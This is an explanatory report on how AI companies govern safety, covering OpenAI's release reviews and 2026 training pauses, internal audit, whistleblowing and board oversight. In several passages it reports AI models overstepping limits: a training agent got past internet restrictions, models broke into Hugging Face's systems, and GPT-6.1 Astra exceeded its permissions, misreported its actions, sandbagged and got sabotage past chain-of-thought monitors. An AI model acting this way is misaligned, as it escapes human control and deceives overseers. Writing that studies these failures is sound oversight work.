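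The group then recommends release, more testing, or different conditions and safeguards. If leadership approves the release, it also accepts the remaining risk. Under OpenAI's published rules, leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes the final decision within the group. Leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The board may reverse leadership's decisions.

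This is a weaker check than NASA's, where a board independent of the project briefs the person who decides. At OpenAI, the executives appoint their own advisers and also answer for revenue and launch dates. Still, one person is clearly responsible, the advisers must record their decisions and reasons, and any employee can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation. An executive who overruled the advisers would probably have to explain why to colleagues.

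The larger problem is the group's standard, which requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, it is very unclear how much assurance would be enough. OpenAI plans to set a target for how well each safeguard must work, but it chooses the target separately for each deployment.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework contains a more promising rule. When the company accepts a risk, it must document why, including the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons would no longer hold. For example, if staff wrote that a model is acceptable because it cannot reach the internet, anyone who saw it do so would know that the approval had lapsed.

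### What OpenAI stopped in 2026

| Date | What OpenAI held back | What only OpenAI can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | Astra work that did not meet the new security requirements | How much work stopped, and whether all of it met the requirements before it resumed |
| August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models intended for release; also the largest planned run, which was still on hold on August 18 | Whether the pause delayed any release, and what evidence would let the largest run start |
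| September 20 to October 1 | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | When the wider halt began, and what tests ended it |
| September 28 | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | The model's scores, the pass mark, and how far staff were already using the model |

The August 7 restrictions are close to how a capability threshold should work. OpenAI reached a conclusion one evening from expert assessments and several days of test results, and announced the restrictions the next day. It acted on a suspicion without waiting for proof.

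When OpenAI disclosed the pause in reinforcement learning, Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, told reporters that researchers could not proceed with their workloads until the training runs met the new requirements, however long that took (Business Today, *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). Researchers lost working time, but the pause may not have hurt customers, since Astra came out 16 days later. It is less clear what happened to the largest run. OpenAI later arranged for METR to assess alignment and monitoring on its largest reinforcement learning run (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*), so a run of that kind is probably under way or planned.

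The September halt began when an agent in training got past OpenAI's network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. The safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded, according to an OpenAI report quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The first assumption was wrong, but the monitor did raise an alert after 15 minutes, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

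The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, which left staff unsure whether it was supposed to stop. A person finally stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. In August OpenAI had set a limit of 30 minutes for its most serious alerts, after which staff should pause the activity unless they could show that the alarm was false. If this alert was in that class, the response took about five times as long as the limit. Control Room should help with the technical part of this failure because it doesn't depend on each job's own code to shut the job down, but staff would still have to decide to use it.

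Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on October 1, after 11 days. That count appears to start from the incident. OpenAI stopped only the affected run at first and decided on the wider halt later, so most of its research may have been paused for less than 11 days. The halt is still the strongest evidence that OpenAI will stop expensive work, because it covered all of the company's most capable models. OpenAI also abandoned the model involved, although the training had correctly penalized the agent's actions.

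GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to the Astra released in September, is the best example of a routine safety review stopping a release. OpenAI had intended to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. In tests, it went beyond the tasks it had permission to do and sometimes misreported its own actions. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had also become more persistent on hard tasks. Persistence is useful to customers, but it also makes a model push past restrictions, so OpenAI had to weigh that benefit against the risk.

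OpenAI made this decision without an accident forcing it, and announced it the day before its developer conference, when a new model would have been welcome. But it had released a very capable model less than four weeks earlier and was under heavy scrutiny, so the delay may have hurt it less than usual. It would be harder to delay a model that fell slightly short just after a rival had taken the lead.

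### When reviewers share the same evidence

OpenAI describes its protections as "defense in depth", meaning that if one layer fails, others should catch the problem. Extra layers help less if they fail for the same reasons.

Suppose that a model has a dangerous flaw, and that three reviewers each miss such flaws 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 of cases, or 0.8%. Now suppose that half of each reviewer's misses come from evidence that all three share, such as a test that can't detect the flaw. In 10% of cases, the shared evidence hides the flaw from everyone. In the other 90%, each reviewer misses it one time in nine, which keeps each one's total at 20%. The chance that all three miss it is

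c + (1 − c) × rⁿ = 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ ≈ 10.1%

where *c* is the chance that the shared evidence hides the flaw, *r* is each reviewer's miss rate when it doesn't, and *n* is the number of reviewers. Reliability engineers use a close relative of this formula, the beta-factor model, for backup equipment that a single cause can disable all at once.

| Share of each reviewer's misses that comes from common evidence | Chance that all three miss the flaw |
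|---|---|
| None | 0.8% |
| A tenth | 2.6% |
| A quarter | 5.4% |
| Half | 10.1% |
| All | 20% |

If reviewers share half their misses, adding a fourth lowers the chance that all of them miss a problem only from 10.1% to 10.0%. Giving one of the first three a different source of evidence would help far more.

The 20% and the half are invented. The formula assumes that the reviewers are equally good, that they all miss a flaw when the evidence is bad, and that their other mistakes are unrelated. It also assumes that one objection is enough to stop the model, which may be the least realistic assumption. If two of three independent reviewers had to object, a flaw would get through 10.4% of the time, about as often as when half the misses are shared. At OpenAI the reviewers only advise, so a flaw can get through even when they find it.

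The September safety case shows how reviewers who rely on the same evidence can make the same mistake. Anyone who judged the training run from that document would have started with the same false belief about internet access, so more reviewers would not have helped. The monitor helped because it tracked the agent's actions and did not depend on the network restrictions.

Monitoring also has a weakness, which OpenAI disclosed when it released Astra. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on tests deliberately, the model could do so undetected, and it could sometimes get sabotage past the internal monitors. A model that did this on its own initiative could undermine both the capability tests and the monitoring, though they look like separate layers. These results are evidence of a risk to future reviews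 more than of a failure in this one, because OpenAI got them mostly by instructing Astra to evade detection, and in ordinary tests Astra broke security rules less often than its predecessor.

Human reviewers can also rely on the same source without noticing. When an AI agent submits code, it attaches its own account of what it did and why, and reviewers tend to go along with it, according to an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and the nonprofit SaferAI, described in Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026). Two people who read the same account therefore provide less than two independent reviews.

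Astra's release also shows the value of fresh evidence. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran different simulations and found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorized supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on. Both results can be true, but a decision-maker who saw only the first would have been too optimistic about Astra's safety.

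### Gates that come too late

According to OpenAI, in 2023 it had a joint Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft that had to approve any model above a certain level of capability before either company could release it. GPT-4 was the first model the board reviewed. The board focused on deployment and did not consider whether to train a model.

Tying safety reviews to release made sense when a model could do little harm until customers had it. By July 2026 it no longer did, since the models that broke into Hugging Face's systems were running in internal tests. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared the incident to a new airplane that crashed on a test flight and "fell on people who weren't even passengers". The same article describes a slower danger, that a flawed model could put errors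 into the systems that train and test its successors long before anyone reviewed it for release. OpenAI had increased the share of its computing power used for writing internal AI code a hundredfold in six months.

Safety reviews can only happen so early, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. If OpenAI's forecasts suggest a severe risk, its framework lets staff choose a partly trained version of the model and review that. The company can also prepare safeguards before a training run begins, which usually takes less work than adding them later. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to go through its research workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

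Even a correctly placed safety review can come too late if staff move past it before the evidence is ready. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers warn that employees may get access to a model before its tests are complete or before anyone has built a suitable monitor, leaving the company to rely on a monitor designed around the previous model's behavior. They also found that companies' public documents name a role that can approve temporary use of a model before an audit finishes, but none that can withdraw the approval. Their study covers a hypothetical developer based on public statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so it shows what could go wrong at such a company, not what has. Help Net Security reported the study in June. Three months later, OpenAI's staff were unsure whether a run should have stopped, a confusion similar to what one would expect from such a gap.

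### Changing the criteria under pressure

OpenAI has changed its safety requirements for releasing models. In 2024, it would not release a model that scored above "Medium" risk until safeguards lowered the score to "Medium". In its 2025 framework, OpenAI dropped the "Medium" category and stopped rerunning capability tests with safeguards switched on, a method it now calls flawed.

The change makes good technical sense because a model that refuses to answer during a test may still have the dangerous ability, and a clever user may find a way to bring it out. Testing each safeguard directly is more informative. But the old rule produced a result that outsiders could check against a fixed limit. Under the new rule, OpenAI could release a model at the Critical level once its leadership was satisfied with the safeguards.

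Karnofsky (2024) defended this kind of revision in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*. He argued that rigorous risk management could take decades to mature, so companies should publish rough commitments early and improve them, much as they do with products. Critics would do better to ask how often a company revises its rules and whether it settles the questions it left open than to attack the first version for lacking rigor.

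That argument is persuasive for rules that nobody has had to apply yet. It is less persuasive when a finished model is awaiting release, because outsiders can't tell whether a company that changes its rules has learned from experience or given in to pressure. A simple remedy would be to keep the old criteria for any model already under review, unless the new ones are stricter. Most of OpenAI's visible changes in 2026 made its safeguards stricter, with more monitoring, more isolation and earlier alignment work. The rewritten framework will be the more important test, especially whether it keeps the rule about halting development at the Critical level.

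### Gates at other companies

METR found that companies' safety policies are distinct but tend to share some elements, including conditions for halting development, a testing schedule and some form of oversight. The policies that Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI published in 2025 show how much the details can vary. The companies may have revised them since.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* comes closest to OpenAI's current process. When a model reaches a "critical capability level", the company reviews a safety case before external launch. If the level concerns the ability to speed up AI research, the company also reviews a safety case before large-scale internal deployment. A corporate governance body decides whether the case is good enough.

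Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, from February 2025, first identified catastrophic outcomes and then assessed how much a model would contribute to them. If the model would uniquely enable one, Meta would stop development. If it would give significant help but not be enough on its own, Meta would not release it and would limit access to a core research team. The second rule in effect strictly limited internal use, since most staff could not use the model. Senior leaders made the decision.

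Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, also from February 2025, used benchmark results as an early signal that a model needed a deeper assessment. Executive officers or their delegates then decided whether to deploy the model. The case put to them included an argument that its benefits outweighed the remaining risk. This in effect let them approve exceptions, because a large enough benefit could justify almost any risk.

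xAI's *Risk Management Framework*, from August 2025, had the most exact criteria. For example, its model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about subjects such as biological weapons, and should lie less than half the time on a test of honesty called MASK. Anyone can tell whether a model has passed such a test, which is a real advantage over "sufficiently minimize". But a model that lies 45% of the time would pass, so a precise limit can still be a very lenient one.

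At Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, the final decision rested with people inside the company, as it does at OpenAI.

### When rivals do less

A company's release requirements can also depend on its competitors, if its rules allow it. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, but it must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, publicly acknowledge that it is doing so, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

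These are real restrictions, and the public admission is probably the most useful because it would be embarrassing. The last condition still allows a large drop in safeguards. If a reckless developer blocks 40% of dangerous requests and OpenAI blocks 95%, OpenAI could drop to 50% and still be the more careful of the two. Every other company with a similar clause could do the same, so the least careful developer would set the standard for all of them. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met. Once a dangerous system is widely available, it is easy to argue that another one adds little risk.

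Rivals can influence a review even if OpenAI never invokes the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it routinely considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. The group could therefore accept weaker safeguards in an ordinary review, and OpenAI might never have to announce an adjustment.

In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing for expected stock market listings at the time. OpenAI paused even though its rival carried on, but it is much less certain that it would accept a six-month delay on the same terms.

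## Who answers for a safety project, and who checks the work

Even when nobody is asking for a pause, a safety project may need chips that a product team also wants, or a change to another department's system, and somebody has to be senior enough to get them.

### What a sponsor does

The sponsor of a safety project answers for missed dates and settles disputes between departments, while a project manager runs the work. Suppose a team building a filter against dangerous requests falls a month behind. If the cause is a bug, the manager can deal with it. If the product team refuses to install the filter because it slows down the chatbot, the manager cannot overrule it, because the product team has a different boss. The sponsor can go to that boss, or to the chief executive, and get a decision.

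The British government formalizes this role by appointing a *senior responsible owner* for each of its largest projects. It publishes each owner's letter of appointment, which sets out what the project must achieve, what the owner may decide alone, and how much of their working time the project should take. Since 2014, parliamentary committees have been able to question the owners about their own decisions, whereas civil servants normally speak for their ministers.

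Publishing the name of a project's owner doesn't ensure that the person stays in the job. Universal Credit, a huge reform of British welfare payments, had several owners in its troubled early years and then kept one, Neil Couling, for about a decade from 2014. The program recovered, but it also got far more time than ministers had first allowed, so steady ownership doesn't fully explain the recovery.

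British banking rules go further by adding a legal penalty. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers could avoid blame by pleading ignorance or saying a committee had made the decision. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016, a bank must give regulators a written statement of what each senior manager is responsible for, and a map showing that the statements leave no gaps. If the bank breaks a rule, regulators can fine the manager responsible for that area, provided they can show the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

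The TSB case is the closest to an AI company's problems. In April 2018 the bank moved its customers to a new computer system, which failed, and up to 1.9 million people lost access to their accounts. A sister company had built the system and assured TSB that it was ready. Five years later the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not made sure the bank tested those assurances. An AI executive who told the board that full monitoring was in place, relying on an engineer's word, would also have to answer for whether the claim had been tested.

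Regulators have fined few people under the regime, so it is hard to tell how much of its effect comes from fear of a fine and how much from having to write down who does what. An AI company could write this down with little effort and without a regulator.

### The officers AI companies name

Anthropic comes closest to doing so. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for a Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff who is responsible for carrying out the policy. GovAI traces the commitment to appoint one back to the first version, in 2023. The officer's duties are broad:

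- approve decisions to train or deploy models, based on the company's risk assessments
- review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy
- oversee the policy's implementation, including whether the work has enough resources
- receive and deal with reports that someone has broken the policy
- interpret the policy where it is unclear, and propose changes to it

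Together with the chief executive, the officer also gives final approval to each Risk Report and to any plans that depend on it.

The policy does not name the officer. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, reported in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, held the post in December 2025. Kaplan had taken over from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, in October 2024.

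Kaplan's role is fully a sponsor's job because it includes resources, and as a co-founder he has the standing to win an argument over them. But the role also combines duties that most organizations would separate. He approves models, interprets the rules for approving them, and receives complaints that someone has ignored those rules. As chief science officer, he also has a stake in the research that produces the models.

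Anthropic's alignment goal shows how much discretion the officer has. In it, Anthropic wrote that the officer "can (and usually will)" allow temporary internal use of a new model before its alignment audit is complete, as long as the company finishes the audit and seeks a second approval within a reasonable time. Anthropic promised that its Risk Reports would examine these decisions. It retired the goal in October, and it is unclear whether the promise about audits still applies.

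Other companies disclose less. OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate decides on releases, but its Frontier Governance Framework assigns responsibility to companies instead of people. OpenAI OpCo LLC answers for compliance in California, and OpenAI Ireland Limited does so in the European Union, where its directors oversee severe risks. Those directors can do this well only with good information from San Francisco and some power over what happens there, and the framework describes neither. In its 2025 framework, xAI said it intended to appoint a "risk owner" for each major danger, such as cyberattacks, which is sensible, but it did not say who the owners would be.

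Neither Anthropic's public Roadmap nor its archive of past goals appears to name an owner for any individual goal, even by job title. This is a little surprising, since Anthropic says that many of the goals require people to coordinate "across reporting lines", which is when a project most needs a sponsor. The company may well have assigned owners privately. The Responsible Scaling Officer formally answers for the whole Roadmap, but one person with another large job can't watch every project closely.

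Leaving out who owns a goal matters most when the goal slips. When Anthropic delayed its extreme-security project in May in favor of its broader security goal, an outsider couldn't tell whether one person owned both goals and chose between them, or whether the delayed project's owner objected and was overruled. The first would be ordinary management, but the second would be a warning that the project lacked a strong enough sponsor. Anthropic has a fair reason not to name security staff, since hackers might target them, but publishing a job title such as "head of security" wouldn't help hackers.

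### Two safety teams at OpenAI

OpenAI has twice announced a major safety effort and later broken up, or substantially reorganized, the team behind it.

In July 2023 OpenAI created the Superalignment team to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over the four years.

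The promise was much looser than it sounded. OpenAI set no yearly amounts, so it could have kept its word by handing over most of the promised computing power in the final year. The promise also covered only a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. If OpenAI's total had doubled every year, that amount would have been 10% of the total in 2024, 5% in 2025 and 2.5% in 2026. Nobody outside OpenAI could check whether it kept the promise, because it did not publish how much computing power it had or how much the team received.

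The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI folded the remaining members into its wider research, Fortune (2024) reported. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also said his disagreements with the leadership had reached a breaking point, according to The National's *Former OpenAI executive says safety has taken a backseat* (2024). Soon afterward the journalist Jeremy Kahn, citing about half a dozen people who knew the team's work, reported that it had never received close to 20% and that leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

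OpenAI said it was integrating the team more deeply into its research to help the company reach its safety goals. John Schulman, another co-founder, took over alignment research. Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied to Leike that he was right and the company had "a lot more to do", but none of these responses answered the question about the chips.

The team began with a strong sponsor in Sutskever, who was both chief scientist and a board member. In November 2023 he voted to dismiss Altman, who returned within days, and Sutskever lost his board seat. Leike said the trouble over computing power was worst in the months before his own departure. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the pledge depended on Sutskever's influence and weakened when he lost it. The pledge would have had a better chance of being kept if it had set a quarterly amount of computing power and required a second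 executive to account for it.

The facts about OpenAI's Preparedness team are more disputed. OpenAI set up the team in 2023 to assess catastrophic risks from its models and design ways to contain them. Its first head, Aleksander Madry of MIT, moved to a job on AI reasoning in 2024, and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, later moved on too. OpenAI then advertised the post at $550,000 a year plus equity, and in February 2026 gave it to Dylan Scandinaro, a former Anthropic engineer. Altman called him by far the best candidate he had met and said he would "sleep better tonight", according to Mint's *'Things to move fast'*.

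Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, left in July. Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that the company would replace the role with an executive in charge of both research and safety. On August 17 the Financial Times reported that at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, the company had disbanded its Preparedness team as part of "streamlining" before its stock market listing.

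OpenAI denied this the next day. Its spokesperson said the team still existed, and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget corrected its story and wrote that the only change was that Scandinaro no longer led the team. In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report and that the two accounts agreed on the main arrangement, in which senior staff in existing teams were now responsible for separate subjects.

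OpenAI lost a leader whose whole job was preparedness, less than six months after he started, but it isn't certain that the company dissolved the team. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework still lists the "Head of Preparedness" among the people who may propose changes to the framework, and the spokesperson did not mention a successor in the statement.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the change would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech. The company gave almost the same explanation for ending its Superalignment team in 2024. The explanation has some merit, because a biologist who works alongside the people training a model learns about problems sooner than one who waits for the finished model. OpenAI also continued its assessments, which led it to restrict work on Astra about a week after the reported change.

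The drawback is that nobody below Jain clearly has the job of looking at all the risks together, and some of the worst incidents involve more than one subject. The models that broke into Hugging Face had strong hacking skills and also did something nobody had asked them to do. A cyber specialist and an alignment specialist could each reasonably have assumed the other was watching for it. Jain can prevent this if she has the time and the authority to overrule the research side, but the head of safety has many other duties, and OpenAI had already put one executive over both research and safety.

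### Three lines, and the case for internal audit

The standard way to divide this work at banks and insurers is the *three lines model*. The Institute of Internal Auditors publishes the best-known version. In the first line, the people who create a risk manage it day to day. In the second, separate specialists set standards, advise those people and challenge them. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether both groups are doing what they claim and reports to the board.

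The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI builds on the same idea and adds a role for the board. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to define four kinds of responsibility.

| Responsibility in the EU code | Task | Who might hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise how the company assesses and reduces severe risks | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee |
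| Ownership | Manage the risks and respond to serious incidents | Executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the heads of research and product |
| Support and monitoring | Help the risk owners and check their work | An executive who does not run those activities, such as a chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Tell the board whether the whole process works | The head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate |

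Signatories also agree to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The Superalignment team could have cited that commitment if the code had existed in 2023.

The code lists the arrangement in the last column as one way to comply, so a company may organize itself differently. The arrangement is still useful for assessing the job titles at Anthropic and OpenAI. A chief science officer who approves models, or one executive over research and safety, is a good risk owner in the code's terms, because that person can change how the research is done. The same person is a poor monitor, but either company can fix this by giving the monitoring to someone else, and may have done so without announcing it.

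Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, has made the fullest case for internal audit, the part of oversight that AI companies most often lack. In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024), he argues that careful risk management is unusually important because dangerous abilities can appear without warning and a company can't easily undo a release. Yet a company's board has little way to check independently whether its risk management is working. Internal auditors could find practices that exist only on paper, give directors a more accurate picture of the risk than management does, and serve as a contact for whistleblowers.

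An audit can miss unmonitored AI sessions if they are rare or if the sample is drawn from an incomplete list. If one session in 100 goes unmonitored at a company, a random sample of 200 has about an 87% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). If one in 1,000 goes unmonitored, the chance falls to about 18%. It also matters who supplies the list of sessions. An audit of the overnight coding monitor in the earlier example would have missed the forgotten cluster if the auditors had sampled from the monitor's own records, which did not include it. An auditor with no stake in the result would be more likely to start from the electricity bill or the inventory of chips.

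Schuett acknowledges that internal audits have drawbacks. They add friction, because engineers have to spend time documenting their decisions and answering questions instead of building. Senior managers can capture the auditors, for instance by influencing their budget or promotions, so the board should control both. Audits also depend on the auditors' expertise. Someone who has spent a career checking loan approvals may not notice that a model's safety test is worthless, and the people who would notice can earn much more by training models. Schuett concludes that internal audit may not be enough, but that it is an obvious first step companies should not skip.

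The parliamentary commission that proposed the Senior Managers Regime found that the three lines of defence had given banks a misplaced sense of security before the financial crisis. The staff who brought in revenue had more status than those who were supposed to challenge them. So many people were involved in managing risk that each could easily assume somebody else was handling it. This is a good argument for having a named owner as well as an audit team. An AI company could easily make the same mistake if its researchers outrank everyone else.

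The Accord's signatories have until December 31 to form an internal team that monitors safety. Whether that team counts as internal audit will depend on who can fire its leader.

Anthropic already has two reviews that resemble audits. Besides the yearly outside review of its procedures, it promises regular internal reviews of how it carries out its policy. The policy does not specify who conducts the internal reviews or whether those reviewers are independent of the Responsible Scaling Officer, and it does not commit Anthropic to publishing the outside review.

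One earlier review did become public. In October 2024 Anthropic listed where it had fallen short in its first year under the policy. It had finished one round of model tests three days late, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The company thought these lapses posed minimal risk, according to its online log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). It decided that it needed to track its compliance better and make its rules more flexible, and it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six.

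This was candid, and rushed tests can be worse than late ones. But the people who missed the deadline were also the ones who judged it too strict. An auditor who reported to the board might have reached the same conclusion, and it would have been more convincing.

### When staff report a problem

Employees see the work every day, unlike auditors, who visit only occasionally. Anthropic gives its staff an emergency channel for reporting harmful uses of its products, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations of its policy. In December 2025 it published its rules for the anonymous channel, which runs on software from an outside company, NAVEX. In March 2026 it posted a revision that added more ways to report and let employees ask informally whether something might be a violation.

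Reports can go to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not work under that officer. Anthropic promises to investigate each one promptly, protect whoever made it from retaliation, and update the board every quarter on all reports, including those it could not substantiate. It must tell the board promptly about any confirmed violation that poses a material safety risk.

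The hardest case is a complaint about the officer. Under Anthropic's 2025 rules, it went to the president, Daniela Amodei, who was also a director and is the chief executive's sister. The current policy requires at least one recipient to be a board member, but she would have met that requirement, so it does not guarantee more independence. The rule would be stronger if it required a director from outside the company's management.

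The British bank Barclays had a whistleblowing policy in 2016, when it received anonymous letters criticizing a recently hired employee. Its chief executive, Jes Staley, ignored the policy and tried to find out who had written one of the letters. Regulators fined him £642,430 in 2018.

AIWI cites figures on American financial whistleblowers that suggest internal reporting is both normal and risky. In 2021, 75% of the whistleblowers in successful Securities and Exchange Commission cases had first reported internally, as had 95% of those in the retaliation cases the agency documented. The two groups are different, so the figures don't give the odds of retaliation. Still, the pattern is unsurprising, because a company can only retaliate over a complaint it knows about.

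California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some whistleblowers at AI companies. A frontier developer may not punish or silence a covered employee who reports that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law's transparency rules. The employee can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with officers and directors at least quarterly, except with any officer or director accused in the report.

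The law also helps employees in court. Once a worker shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the worker anyway for independent reasons. A worker who wins can recover legal fees.

The main gap is that the definition of a covered employee includes only people whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of the safety team qualifies, but a sales engineer who happens to find a hidden test result may not, and a contractor does not. California's general whistleblower law still protects any employee who reports illegal conduct. The gap matters because people outside the safety team are the most likely to notice problems that the team has missed or hidden.

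It is also hard to tell how well any of these channels works. As of December 2025, four of the six major AI companies that AIWI tracks had published only fragments of their whistleblowing policies or nothing at all. OpenAI released its policy in October 2024, after a scandal over exit agreements that threatened to take away former staff's shares if they criticized the company. AIWI also wants companies to publish how many reports they receive, what happens to them and how many are anonymous. The share of anonymous reports would be particularly useful, because staff who trust a system tend to sign their names.

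### Twelve companies' promises, graded

The best comparison of companies' arrangements comes from SaferAI, a French nonprofit. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. They gave each company a score on each criterion, along with the passage it was based on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

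Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% | 55 |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% | 31 |
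| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% | 11 |

In the table, the best practices in risk analysis add up to only 28%, probably because nobody yet knows how to measure some of these dangers. The best practices in governance, which covers who makes decisions, who challenges and audits them, and what the board does, add up to 75%. For most of the governance measures the researchers looked for, at least one AI company has already made a substantial written commitment that the others could copy without any new science.

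The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero, and only Anthropic described a similar position. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Many frameworks also left unclear who has the final decision or a veto, and used phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development.

These grades are based on companies' documents, not their conduct, so a company with a low score may have an excellent audit team it has never written about, and one with a high score may ignore its own rules. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that the scoring required judgment. They also took their standard from a framework that SaferAI itself had helped propose, so a company with a different but sound approach could lose points. Some of the grades are out of date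 because Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026.

The wording of a company's safety framework has legal consequences. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is unclear. It is much easier to show that a company missed a quarterly report it promised its board than that it broke a promise to "consider" a pause. The law therefore gives companies a reason to promise less, unless it also sets minimum commitments.

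## What the board sees and what it can stop

Reports to a board are useful only if the directors can act on them in time. The directors' strongest power is to dismiss the chief executive, which is so drastic that most boards rarely use it. OpenAI's directors used it in November 2023, and the chief executive was back five days later. OpenAI and Anthropic have since given their oversight bodies smaller powers, such as delaying a release or asking for an outside review.

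### How OpenAI's safety committee got a veto

OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, two weeks after the leaders of the Superalignment team resigned. OpenAI (2024) named board chair Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and chief executive Sam Altman as the four directors who would lead it. Five senior employees joined them, including the chief scientist and the heads of security and preparedness. Altman was therefore helping to oversee his own management, and most of the other members worked for him. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board.

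The committee's first job was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safeguards, which also led to improvements in the committee itself. Altman and his staff were no longer listed as members in OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), published that September. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and the other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and the retired general Paul Nakasone. Executives would brief the committee on safety tests for major releases and report regularly on models already in use. The committee and the full board could delay a release until the company had dealt with their concerns.

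The committee's current powers date from October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before allowing it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by members of two advocacy groups that regard the restructuring as a major loss for the public, reviews each one. The SSC is now a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints and can remove the company's directors. The SSC can make the company reduce a risk, if necessary by halting a release, and has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. Its chair cannot be a director of the company but can observe the company's board meetings.

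The attorneys general also required the company's directors, on safety and security matters, to ignore stockholders' financial interests and consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

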